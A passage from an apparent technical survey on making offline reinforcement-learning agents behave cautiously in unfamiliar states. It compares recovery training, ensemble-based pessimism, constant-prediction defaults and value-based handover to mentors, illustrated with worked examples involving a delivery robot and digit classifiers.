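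Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on separately trained dynamics models. But DASP also scores next states that its own networks predict, so a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar state would distort its score too. They checked that the score separates a trained policy's actions from random ones. For Cheetah, it averaged 0.64 for the trained policy and 0.38 for random actions. However, this check started from states in the dataset, where predictions should be most reliable.

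DASP had the highest average score on 15 datasets of walking robots, at 89.0, compared with 86.2 for OSR-10 (OSR with ten Q-functions) and 76.3 for SCAS. Its results after disturbances are less impressive. The table shows how much the scores of agents trained on medium data fell after the longest disturbance, calculated from their scores with and without it.

| Robot | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|
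| Hopper | 17.3% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Walker | 19.5% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Cheetah | 27.8% | 24.3% | 22.4% |

(The paper reports smaller losses for DASP, between 14.4% and 20.5%, but these do not match its benchmark scores.) DASP still finished slightly ahead of OSR-10 on Walker and Cheetah, mainly because it started from a higher score. More flexible targets seem to have improved ordinary performance more than recovery.

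Density can also be a poor guide to safety. In the lava gridworld from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, at the point where the safe route and the lava route split, the lava route has four times the density. DASP's recovery term would favour the lava route unless the cap removed this difference, and only the Q-values could outweigh that term.

### How far the training reaches

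Adding noise to recorded states creates unfamiliar states close to them. With the setting used for SCAS, fewer than one in a thousand changes to a single measurement exceed 0.01. This may be enough to teach the delivery robot to correct a slight drift towards the wall. But if a passer-by shoves the robot two metres into the passage, its new state resembles none of the noisy copies, and the actor must extrapolate again.

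Adding more noise does not always help. Mao and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on every task in one set of tests when they raised the noise scale to 1, likely because a large displacement can make the training task impossible. If noise moves a corridor state to the other side of a wall, the loss still trains the policy to get the robot back to the corridor in a single step. No action can do this, so the policy learns to drive the robot at the wall.

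SDC, SCAS and DASP also need their predictions to be accurate outside the data. Looking only one step ahead keeps errors from accumulating over a long simulated route, but that step starts in an unfamiliar state. If the passage has a smoother floor than the corridor, the model may predict that the robot will stop and turn within half a metre when it actually slides for two metres. OSR avoids forward prediction, but its inverse model has the same problem if an action has a different effect in the unfamiliar state.

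A single step towards familiar states is also weak evidence that the robot can get back to them. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of a safe policy covers the whole return path, while the recovery losses reward only the next step. If a door has locked behind the robot, a step towards the corridor can bring it closer to familiar states without helping it get out.

Even where a way back exists, it may be dangerous. Suppose "return" takes the robot past an open lift shaft, so that its true value is −80 instead of 6. "Stop", with a value of 2, would then be the cautious choice. SCAS evaluates the state that the robot should reach, but not the manoeuvre that takes it there. The Q-value terms in SCAS and DASP apply only in recorded states. OSR uses Q-values in displaced states, but they help only if the critic's estimates reflect the danger of the shaft.

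The car in its first snow has a different problem, because no action leads to a dry road. A recovery policy may still restore the parts of the familiar state that it can, such as speed. If the recordings show only dry roads at 80 km/h, every familiar next state includes that speed. Slowing to 40 km/h is sensible in snow, but it moves the car even further from the data, so a policy trained to return to familiar states might accelerate.

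## Making the ranking of actions favour the cautious one

When a driving agent meets snow for the first time, no recovery policy can return it to a dry road, so it needs another reason to rank braking above driving on at full speed. One option is to use an ensemble of models and lower the value of each action according to how much the models disagree about it. A single network may also tend towards a default prediction in unfamiliar states, and a designer can choose the rewards so that this default favours caution.

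### Disagreement about one action

Suppose an agent has three models of the reward, which all fit its data equally well. It sees an image unlike any in the data and can either guess what the image shows or ask for help. The models predict these rewards:

| | Guess | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Average minus a common penalty of 1 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
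| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.25 |

Guessing ranks above asking for help when the agent averages each action's value across its models, and subtracting the same penalty from both actions doesn't change that. Asking for help ranks higher when the agent uses each action's worst-case value instead. It also ranks higher when the agent subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each average, provided the multiplier exceeds about 0.18, because the models' estimates differ only for guessing. The agent doesn't need a rule that help is safe, but its models must give different values for guessing and the same value for help.

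### Optimising for the worst k of N models

Mohammedalamen and colleagues turned this idea into a working method. In their main task, the agent learns from 60,000 images of handwritten digits and has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh asks for help and always earns 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which the task defines no rewards, so the researchers measure only how often it asks for help.

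The method first trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the reward of each action. Every network starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. The networks end up agreeing on digits, but they may differ on a picture of a boot. The agent then improves its policy in rounds:

1. Draw N networks at random from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the current policy's expected reward under each of them.
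3. Keep the k networks under which the policy does worst, and average their predictions.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that would have done better under that average.

With k = N, k-of-N optimisation is ordinary optimisation of the average. With k = 1 and a large N, it approaches optimisation for the worst case. In between, it approximates conditional value at risk, so "1-of-20" roughly means planning for the worst 5% of models. The experiments used 100 rounds with up to 20 new networks each, so up to 2,000 per task.

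Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best one for this criterion as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee is weak at 100 rounds because, with 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 1.6 in a task whose rewards run from 0 to 1. In practice, performance levelled off early and varied little between runs.

Because the policy can also randomise, guessing is sometimes the robust choice. If three models each favour a different digit, picking among those digits at random earns 1/3 under every model, so even its worst case is better than help. With five models and five different digits, random picking earns only 1/5, which is worse than help.

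### Why help draws no disagreement

A network's last layer computes the predicted reward for asking for help as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, called the bias. If training favours small weights, the easiest way to predict 0.25 for every digit image is to set the weights to zero and the bias to 0.25. The prediction then stays at 0.25 whatever the image shows. The predicted rewards for choosing each of the ten digits must depend on the image, so they can differ between networks.

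This explanation from Mohammedalamen and colleagues doesn't quite match their experiment, because they trained the digit networks without weight decay, the usual way to keep weights small. The data alone may have kept the weights small. The last layer has only 15 weights per action, and the network must give the same output for the help action on all 60,000 images, which nearly forces that action's weights to zero. This argument fails for any feature that is inactive on digits but active on clothing.

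### Digits, clothing and letters

A greedy agent with a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% when it planned for each image separately, but on 29% when it planned for all 10,000 images at once. On letters, the figures were 68% and 6%.

The gap arises because planning for many images at once averages out the networks' disagreement. Suppose each network predicts a reward of 1 for guessing on a third of the images, with a different third for each network, and 0 on the rest. Across 10,000 images, every network's average is close to 0.33, so guessing scores higher than asking for help even under the most pessimistic of 20 networks. On any single image, at least one of the 20 almost certainly predicts 0 for guessing, so asking for help scores higher.

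An agent that has just entered an unfamiliar state faces a single case, so 89% is the more relevant figure. But the agent has to run the whole optimisation after it sees the image to reach that figure. Training the networks for one experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor.

When the 1-of-20 agent did guess on a letter, it was usually one that looks like a digit, such as o, s or z. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, a 2016 paper that helped establish the technique, found the same pattern in networks trained on digits. They agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. Disagreement therefore measures how different an input looks from the training data, and it can miss an input that looks familiar but means something else.

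Too few training images prevent caution, as in the run with 1% of them. Mohammedalamen and colleagues had added a little random noise to the rewards in these runs, so the agent needed many examples to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward. But more images are not always better. Greater robustness made the agent ask for help more often on new images, and this effect was stronger with 6,000 training images than with all 60,000, perhaps because more data make the networks agree more about all images.

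### When the cautious action depends on the situation

In a second digit task, there is no help action, and the stakes rise with the digit. Naming digit a earns a + 1 if the answer is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. With ten equally common digits, a blind guess has the same average value for every a:

0.1 · (a + 1) − 0.9 · (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

The penalty for a wrong answer rises from 0.22 for a 0 to 1.22 for a 9, so the cautious response to a picture of a boot is to name a low digit. Compared with agents that optimised the average, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents systematically chose low digits, and the 5-of-10 agent fell in between.

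The third task adds a help button that is sometimes disconnected. On clothing images, the robust agents asked for help much more than the others when the signal showed help was available. When help was unavailable, they never asked and chose lower digits instead.

This caution reduced accuracy on ordinary digits. Planning for one image at a time with help available, the 1-of-20 agent named 84% of the test digits correctly and asked for help on another 10%. An agent that optimised the average named 99% correctly. When help was unavailable, the 1-of-20 agent's accuracy was 89%, so its caution caused some wrong answers on images that the networks could classify.

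The last experiment requires planning over many steps. A car on a two-lane road can see two spaces ahead but drive up to three spaces per step. It receives a reward of 1 for each space forward, a penalty of 2 for each space in the ditch, and a penalty of twice its speed when it drives over an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during the test.

The data do not show whether hitting an obstacle on the road is harmful. Suppose four in five networks predict no penalty for it, and the fifth predicts the same penalty as for an obstacle in the ditch. Driving over the obstacle at speed 3 is then worth 3 under most networks and 3 − 6 = −3 under the rest, for an average of 1.8. At speed 1 the values are 1 and −1, for an average of 0.6. The average favours speed, while the worst case favours going slowly or steering around the obstacle. This is how Mohammedalamen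 and colleagues explain why their more robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the agents without robustness almost always drove at full speed.

No action has a constant reward in this task, so the robust agent slowed down only because some networks generalised what they had learned about the ditch to the road.

### Uncertainty about where actions lead

The method assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead, and this assumption is hard to remove. If transitions were uncertain, a sound policy might have to depend on the entire history of states, which would make it far too complex to compute. The 2025 journal version by Mohammedalamen and colleagues still addresses uncertainty about rewards. The method also stores a separate choice for each state and evaluates the policy exactly in every round, so it does not yet scale to large problems.

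Zhang and colleagues model uncertainty about the transitions instead. They train an ensemble of dynamics models across several environments. In a new environment, they score each sequence of actions by the outcomes the models predict. If some of the models predicted that a car would slide when it braked hard, braking hard could get a lower score. Their method for avoiding low rewards doesn't need a designer to name the cautious action either, but it has to search over sequences of actions.

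### Disagreement between Q-functions

In offline reinforcement learning, the ensemble can consist of Q-functions, whose values cover rewards and transitions together. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train K of them and define the uncertainty of an action as

U(s,a) = standard deviation of Q₁(s,a), …, Q_K(s,a)

Each Q-function then learns from a lowered target:

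r + γ · [ Q_k(s′,a′) − β · U(s′,a′) ]

If the standard deviations in the delivery robot's passage are 3 for "return", 1 for "stop" and 30 for "press on", β = 1 gives the action-level penalties that made the robot return in the earlier example. The robot presses on if β is below 0.15 and stops if β is above 1.5, because the penalty for the small disagreement about returning then outweighs that action's higher estimated value. β therefore affects which action is treated as the cautious one, as well as how strongly the agent avoids risk.

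Bai and colleagues found that lowering these targets was not enough to control the values of unfamiliar actions. They therefore add "out-of-distribution" training pairs with the target Q_k(s,a) − β′ · U(s,a). These pairs combine states from the dataset with actions from the current policy. The extra training lowers the Q-functions' estimates for unfamiliar actions in the corridor, but it includes no states from the passage.

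In the passage, the penalty depends on how much the Q-functions happen to disagree. Bai and colleagues show that this disagreement rises smoothly with distance from the data in a small demonstration with ten networks and 60 data points in a plane. Their actor also learns only in recorded states, so the penalty does not directly shape what it does in the passage.

### When the models share an error

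Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share, such as failing to predict a staircase. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that, in networks that replace engineering simulations, ensemble members that converge to similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

Such convergence can happen unintentionally. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph networks, which process data about connected items, have different weights but compute nearly the same function. In *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), networks were trained to estimate gravitational acceleration. When the true value was above the training range, their estimates stayed near the top of that range. Their uncertainty estimates should have reflected the lack of training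 data there, but were far smaller than their errors.

Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) averages the predictions within each of ten groups of networks and compares the averages. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 members, the averages differed less, even far from the data, and their disagreement became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This is partly because averaging 64 predictions divides the standard deviation of their errors by 8 if the errors are independent. The paper finds similar patterns in single wide networks, which may behave like an ensemble of their own parts.

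More data can have the same effect. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), uncertainty about which model is correct shrinks as the training set grows, so it becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. This fits the digit experiment, where the link between robustness and caution was stronger with 6,000 images than with 60,000.

A more basic objection comes from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), which argues that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not what the data leave open. One of its examples is a linear model with more weights than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data. In all other directions, each member keeps its random starting weights. If α is the standard deviation of those starting weights, and ℓ is the length of the part of a new input that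 lies outside the data's directions, then the members' predictions differ by

standard deviation = α · ℓ

Doubling α doubles the disagreement, even with the same data. The formula also implies that if a linear model has a separate output for each action, and all the outputs start with the same α, the disagreement in a given state is the same for every action. The penalty then cancels out when actions are compared. The ensemble would disagree as much about help as about any guess, despite thousands of examples in which help earned a reward of 0.25.

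The digit networks avoided this because they learned their features. Their last layer could ignore those features for the help action but not for the digit actions. How well disagreement ranks actions may therefore depend on the network's architecture and training, so a designer would have to test it for each system.

A larger β can sometimes correct for underestimated uncertainty. If every standard deviation were ten times too small, a β ten times larger would restore the ranking. But no choice of β helps if the disagreement is equal across actions, or smallest for the dangerous one.

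### A network's default prediction

A single network offers no disagreement to measure, but its predictions may still change in a regular way as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend towards the constant solution. This is the single prediction f that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

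constant solution = the f that minimises average L(f, y) over the training labels y

The constant prediction that minimises squared error is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the data, so with ten balanced classes it would give each a probability of 10%.

They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several architectures. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier it was to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant solution. Shrinking outputs could explain this in classification networks, but would not explain why networks trained to predict both a value and its spread predicted a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs.

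A trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. For example, a layer might compute 3 times the first feature, ignore the second, and add a bias. A familiar input with features (2, 0) then contributes 6 to the output, while an unfamiliar input of the same length, with features (0.2, 1.99), contributes only 0.6. For unfamiliar inputs, this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

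Second, the accumulated biases have to be close to the constant solution, as they were in the networks that Kang and colleagues examined. The theory is less complete. It shows that, in a simplified network with two classes, the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias matches the constant solution if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, which training does not guarantee.

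### Choosing rewards so that abstaining is the default

A designer can use this tendency by making the cautious action best under the constant solution. Kang and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, always naming the same class is worth

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining earns a reward of 0, so an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward should abstain more often as its predictions approach the constant solution.

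The reward-predicting agent abstained on all four datasets in the experiment. An ordinary classifier, which picks the most probable class, almost never abstained. Abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, so its constant solution gives that action no weight. The two agents earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting agent's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its performance came fairly close to that of a third agent, whose confidence threshold was tuned on the unfamiliar images themselves.

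The same network architecture can thus be cautious or reckless on new inputs, depending on what it learns to predict. These rewards also make the agent stricter about guessing on familiar images, since a guess is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 80% sure. This is a drawback if a wrong answer is not really four times as bad as a right one is good.

### How far predictions have to drift

The digit task seems to contradict this result. Its constant solution also favours caution, because a blind guess is worth 0.1 on average and asking for help is worth 0.25. But the greedy network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images.

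One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that the predictions did not drift far enough. Suppose the highest prediction for a guess starts at 1, as on a familiar image, and moves a fraction λ of the way to the constant solution. In the digit task, help wins when

1 − λ · (1 − 0.1) < 0.25, so λ > 0.83

In the abstention task, abstaining wins when

1 − λ · (1 + 3.5) < 0, so λ > 0.22

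The first agent has to drift five-sixths of the way to the constant solution before it becomes cautious, and the second less than a quarter of the way. The cautious action should therefore not only rank first under the constant solution but lead by a wide margin relative to what a confident guess can earn. In the digit task, a penalty of 4 for wrong answers would reduce the required drift to 0.17.

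Weight decay may also have contributed, since Kang and colleagues used it for digits and the networks in the help task had none. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues still saw the drift in three other networks trained without it. Rotated or noisy images may also affect a network's features differently from pictures of clothing.

### Where the default fails

Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. When they altered digits to mislead the network, its features became larger and its predictions moved away from the constant solution. The other exception was accidental and involved a network that estimated people's ages. It drifted towards the constant solution when they blurred the photographs but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore contain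 a feature that the network responds to strongly, and nobody can yet predict which inputs will contain one.

The size of the input may matter too. A small colour image like those in these tests consists of 3,072 numbers, while the state of the simulated robot Hopper consists of 11. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the outputs of ordinary networks "explode" away from the data in small test problems. A single layer of normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard size, keeps the output of very wide networks bounded however far the input moves, but the bound still permits a value of 9 for "press on".

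*Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims that networks diverge outside their data, but it treats the drift as an exception and limits the claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. It considers the drift more dangerous than divergence in some respects, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion than an absurd one.

Some methods build in caution by design. Choi et al. (2024), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, collect additional "uncertainty data" and train the network to make less confident predictions on them. They report better abstention than existing methods on four datasets with unfamiliar test inputs. This trains the cautious default directly, but the additional data have to resemble what the agent will meet. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, build abstention into the algorithm. Their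 agent selects a trusted region and commits to acting only where the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. Under their assumptions, its average shortfall per decision tends to zero over time. This guarantee applies to an agent that keeps learning from feedback, which a purely offline agent cannot do.

### Defaults learned from recorded choices

Training on recorded behaviour can make the default favour guessing over abstaining. When each training example contains only the action someone took, the constant solution for an action is its average reward over the examples where it was chosen. The value of −3.5 assumes the choices were unrelated to the image. If the data came from an expert who was right 90% of the time, each class would have an average reward of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−4) = 0.5. An agent that drifted to this default would guess, because abstaining is worth 0. The default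 favours abstaining only if the recorded guesses were right less than 80% of the time.

The delivery robot would have the same problem. People drive forward in corridors where driving forward is safe, so the average value of "press on" in the data might be 8, compared with 2 for "stop". In the passage, a Q-function that tended towards these averages would favour pressing on. The better the recorded choices, the more misleading the averages, because each action's average leaves out the occasions when a sensible person chose something else.

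An actor network also has a default action. If it was trained by imitation with squared error, this default is the constant output that minimises the error, which is the average recorded action. For the car in the snow, this could again be its usual dry-road speed.

These cases are inferences from the definition of the constant solution. Kang and colleagues studied single decisions and left imitation, Q-learning and tasks with several steps to later work. Q-learning adds a complication because its targets include the network's own estimates, which change during training.

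### When the two mechanisms meet

The remaining digit tasks show an advantage that an ensemble has over a default, although nobody has compared the two directly. In the task with rising stakes, the constant solution is −0.1 for every action, so a network that reached it would rank all actions equally. A network that drifted only partway there might do worse. If its output for a digit corresponds to a 20% chance that the image shows that digit, the output is 0.02 for naming 0 and 1.02 for naming 9. A slight remaining resemblance to a 9 would then lead a greedy agent to the riskiest answer. Using the ensemble's worst case breaks the tie in favour of 0, because wrongly naming 0 carries the smallest penalty.

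In the task with the help signal, a constant prediction would ignore the signal. If help was available in half of the training examples, the average reward for asking for it is (0.05 − 1.22)/2, or about −0.59, so the agent would by default guess, for a reward of −0.1, even when help was available. The robust agents used the signal correctly because it was familiar and only the image was new. A network might likewise keep responding to the signal while its response to the image faded, but this does not follow from constant prediction alone.

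The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. If every network in an ensemble reaches the same constant solution, the networks no longer disagree and the action-level penalties disappear. In the task with rising stakes, all the networks would then predict −0.1 for every action, so the actions would tie even in the worst case. The 1-of-20 agent's preference for low digits on clothing images means that its networks had not all reached that solution. Disagreement may therefore be most useful at a moderate distance from the data, where the networks have stopped agreeing but their predictions still depend on the input. Further out, the agent's choice would depend on the average rewards in its training data.

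## Handing over control when the value falls too low

Recovery training and action-level penalties both try to make the agent choose well in an unfamiliar state. Alternatively, the agent can let someone else choose. A handover trigger is a rule that passes control to a mentor or a fallback policy when a value or uncertainty estimate crosses a threshold. The simplest version compares the value of the current state with a fixed threshold θ:

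- If V(s) < θ, the mentor picks the action.
- Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a).

Unlike a greedy choice, which depends only on how the values rank, the handover trigger depends on their level. With the threshold θ = 0, the penalty of 20 lowers V(u) from 9 to −11, so the mentor takes over and can send the delivery robot back, which is worth 6 instead of −50.

A trigger also helps when all actions tie at the same floor value, and it can let the critic influence an actor that never compares values. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller according to value estimates. If the policy always picks the same action in a state, the simplest estimate is Q(s, π(s)), the value of the action the actor is about to take. Suppose the critic assigns 2 to "return", 1 to "stop" and −21 to "press on", and the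 actor is about to press on. A trigger with a threshold of 0 fires if it checks the value of the actor's choice, but not if it checks the highest value in the state.

The trigger works only if the pessimistic training lowers V(u). Standard CQL lowers values only in recorded states, so V(u) would stay at 9 and the robot would keep control. *FAR* (2026), which presents a method for robots that retry after a failure, notes that ordinary critics tend to overestimate values in failure states missing from their training data. With such a critic, the trigger can fail to fire in those states.

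### An agent in golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen describe an idealised agent with a value trigger and prove how it behaves. The agent considers every environment that a computer program can generate. It gives an environment with a k-bit description an initial weight of 2^(−k), so simpler environments count for more. It then reweights the environments by how well they predict its observations, and picks the actions with the highest expected value across all of them. An environment's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the theory deals with novel histories instead of unfamiliar states.

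The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments that give a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect real rewards, it has little to gain from a change and much to lose. Rescaling the real rewards into the top of the range that the agent considers possible has the same effect, with L = 199 corresponding to the top 0.5%.

Values here are discounted averages of future rewards, not sums, so they lie between −L and 1:

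V = (1−γ) · expected (r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …)

At each step t, the agent follows these rules:

1. If a mentor has taken over for several steps and has not finished, the mentor continues.
2. If not, the agent calculates the value of its best policy. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor picks the next action.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps, whatever the value is.
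4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action it considers best.

The random handovers are for learning. A pessimistic agent does not explore by itself, so it has to see mentors use a better strategy before it adopts one. These handovers slowly become rarer. With γ = 0.99, they would take up about 70% of the agent's time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

### Why a small probability is enough

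Let p be the probability the agent assigns to receiving −L at every future step, whatever it does. If this does not happen, its value is at most 1. Therefore

V ≤ (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · p

The right-hand side is −1 or lower if p ≥ 2/(L + 1). For L = 199, a 1% probability of permanent disaster forces a handover, however good the agent's prospects are in the other 99% of cases. If it expects an average reward of only 0.5 in those cases, a probability of about 0.75% is enough.

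This probability comes from novel histories. For example, one of the agent's possible environments is identical to the real one until the robot first enters a passage without lights, and gives a reward of −L forever afterwards. Until then, it predicts everything as well as the real environment does, so no amount of past data lowers its weight relative to the real one. The simpler the rule for when the rewards change, the shorter the environment's program and the greater its weight.

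Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a history h by its stopping probability M(h), the probability that a program made of random bits reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end. Over the agent's life, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so fewer than 100 moments can have a novelty of 1% or more.

They prove that p is at least M(h)/2^i, where i is the length in bits of a fixed piece of code that combines an environment with a stopping rule. Combining this with the bound on V gives a safety theorem, with C = 2^(i+1). Its two parts match the two decisions about an unfamiliar state:

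- **Entering it.** When the agent acts for itself, it always picks an action a for which M(ha) < C/(L + 1), where ha is the history extended by that action.
- **Acting in it.** If M(h) ≥ C/(L + 1), the value is −1 or lower, so a mentor acts.

The guarantee about entering unfamiliar states follows because the bound on V also applies to the extended history. An action that made the history too novel would have a value of −1 or lower. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a value above −1, so it cannot pick such an action. In the robot example, the low value would make the robot avoid the shortcut, and if a passer-by pushed it into the passage anyway, the mentor would take over.

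This guarantee covers the agent's action but not the environment's response. A familiar action can still have an unprecedented outcome, and the mentor takes over only after that outcome has happened.

A corollary restates the theorem in terms of events. If a program of K bits can recognise an event and L ≥ 2^(K + constant), the agent is never the first to cause it. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, because one large L covers every event that is simple enough. But each additional bit doubles the L required, and the constants may be large. If i were 20, C would be about 2.1 million. With L = 199, the safety theorem would then guarantee nothing, since no history has a stopping probability above 1.

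### How often the trigger fires

A larger L also means more handovers. Let w be the agent's initial weight for the true environment. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the trigger fires, over an unlimited lifetime, is at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w)

For L = 199, γ = 0.99 and a true environment with a 100-bit description, this is about 1.4 million steps. The number is finite because the agent learns from false alarms. The value can be −1 or lower only if the agent assigns a discounted average probability of at least 1/L to future rewards being negative or missing. Whenever such a prediction fails, the environments that made it lose weight to the true one. For predictions about the next step, the mistaken probabilities sum to at most ln(1/w).

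Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. For any small ε, the number of steps at which its prospects are at least ε worse than that mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), where T is the total number of steps, so the proportion of such steps tends to zero. But several terms in the underlying bound grow with L², and one grows with L³, so greater safety may require much slower learning.

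The performance result compares the agent with the mentor starting from the history the agent has produced. An agent that had wrecked itself would therefore have no regret if a mentor could do no better from that point. The performance result alone gives no protection against disaster, so that protection has to come from the safety theorem.

### Deferring when the mentor might do better

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that uses a relative test instead of a fixed threshold. The agent collects its most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models, where values lie between 0 and 1.

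To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It compares three numbers:

- X is the mentor's value in the sampled world.
- Y is the agent's own worst-case value.
- Z is positive random noise, for instance drawn evenly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. With X = 0.8, it defers 25% of the time when Y = 0.3 and 5% of the time when Y = 0.7. It never defers if Y is above X. The agent therefore also asks for help in familiar situations where the mentor may know a better strategy, while Ebtekar and Cohen use random handovers for that purpose. Like their value trigger, Y = 0 forces the agent to defer when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

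The safety argument is also similar. For any event E that has never happened, one world-model matches the real world until E occurs and pays nothing afterwards. If w_E is the initial weight of this model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time without the mentor is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

With w_E = 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.99999 for a 99% guarantee. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. The result covers events that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they do not show how quickly.

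### Asking for help without using values

An agent can also decide when to ask for help based only on how familiar a state is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose every action carries some risk of catastrophe. The agent never observes this risk and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar state adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between that state and the current one.

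Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible states into many sections, each with one right action and one wrong action, and the right action in one section gives no clue about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that guesses almost everywhere is wrong half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while a mentor who knows the right action in every section is never at risk.

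The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent checks how far the current state is from the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. As the run gets longer, the agent's total additional risk compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the rate of requests.

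This test depends on the proposed action as well as the state. The robot would ask before pressing on if no mentor had ever done so nearby, but it might stop without asking if a mentor had stopped half a metre away. The test doesn't use value estimates, so overestimating the value of pressing on cannot keep the robot from asking.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that also have to earn rewards in environments with irreversible mistakes. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same initial state and follows its own path, so an agent that ruins its prospects early gets no credit for doing well in the ruins. With n numbers in each state, both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests grow roughly as

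T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent running for a million steps would need help on about 3% of them for n = 1, but on about 56% for n = 11, the number of dimensions in Hopper's state. It needs help this often because it has to cover the whole state space with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial offline dataset could considerably reduce the number of requests. Their proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states.

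### Fallback policies in practice

A human mentor is slow and expensive, so many robot systems hand over to a second policy. In *SEVI* (2026), a recovery policy takes over when the main policy proposes an action that is too risky or too uncertain. The main policy regains control once its proposals are acceptable on both counts. *SEVI* trains the recovery policy offline on demonstrations in which people steer a robot from near-failure back to safer states. This resembles the recovery training in SDC and OSR, but uses real rescues instead of recorded states with added noise.

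Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents learn when to hand over control in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. A novice agent first masters a set of training tasks, then faces unfamiliar ones with a simulated expert available. At each step, a coordination policy, trained without access to the expert, decides which of them acts. Each step under the expert's control incurs a reward penalty, which varies between tests from a small fraction of the average reward per step to all of it. At the highest penalty, leaving every step to the expert earns about zero reward.

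Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods across 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and robot manipulation, and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and the methods performed substantially worse than a near-optimal coordination policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Knowing when to ask for help is therefore difficult even when competent help is always available.

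### When the mentor does not know the state either

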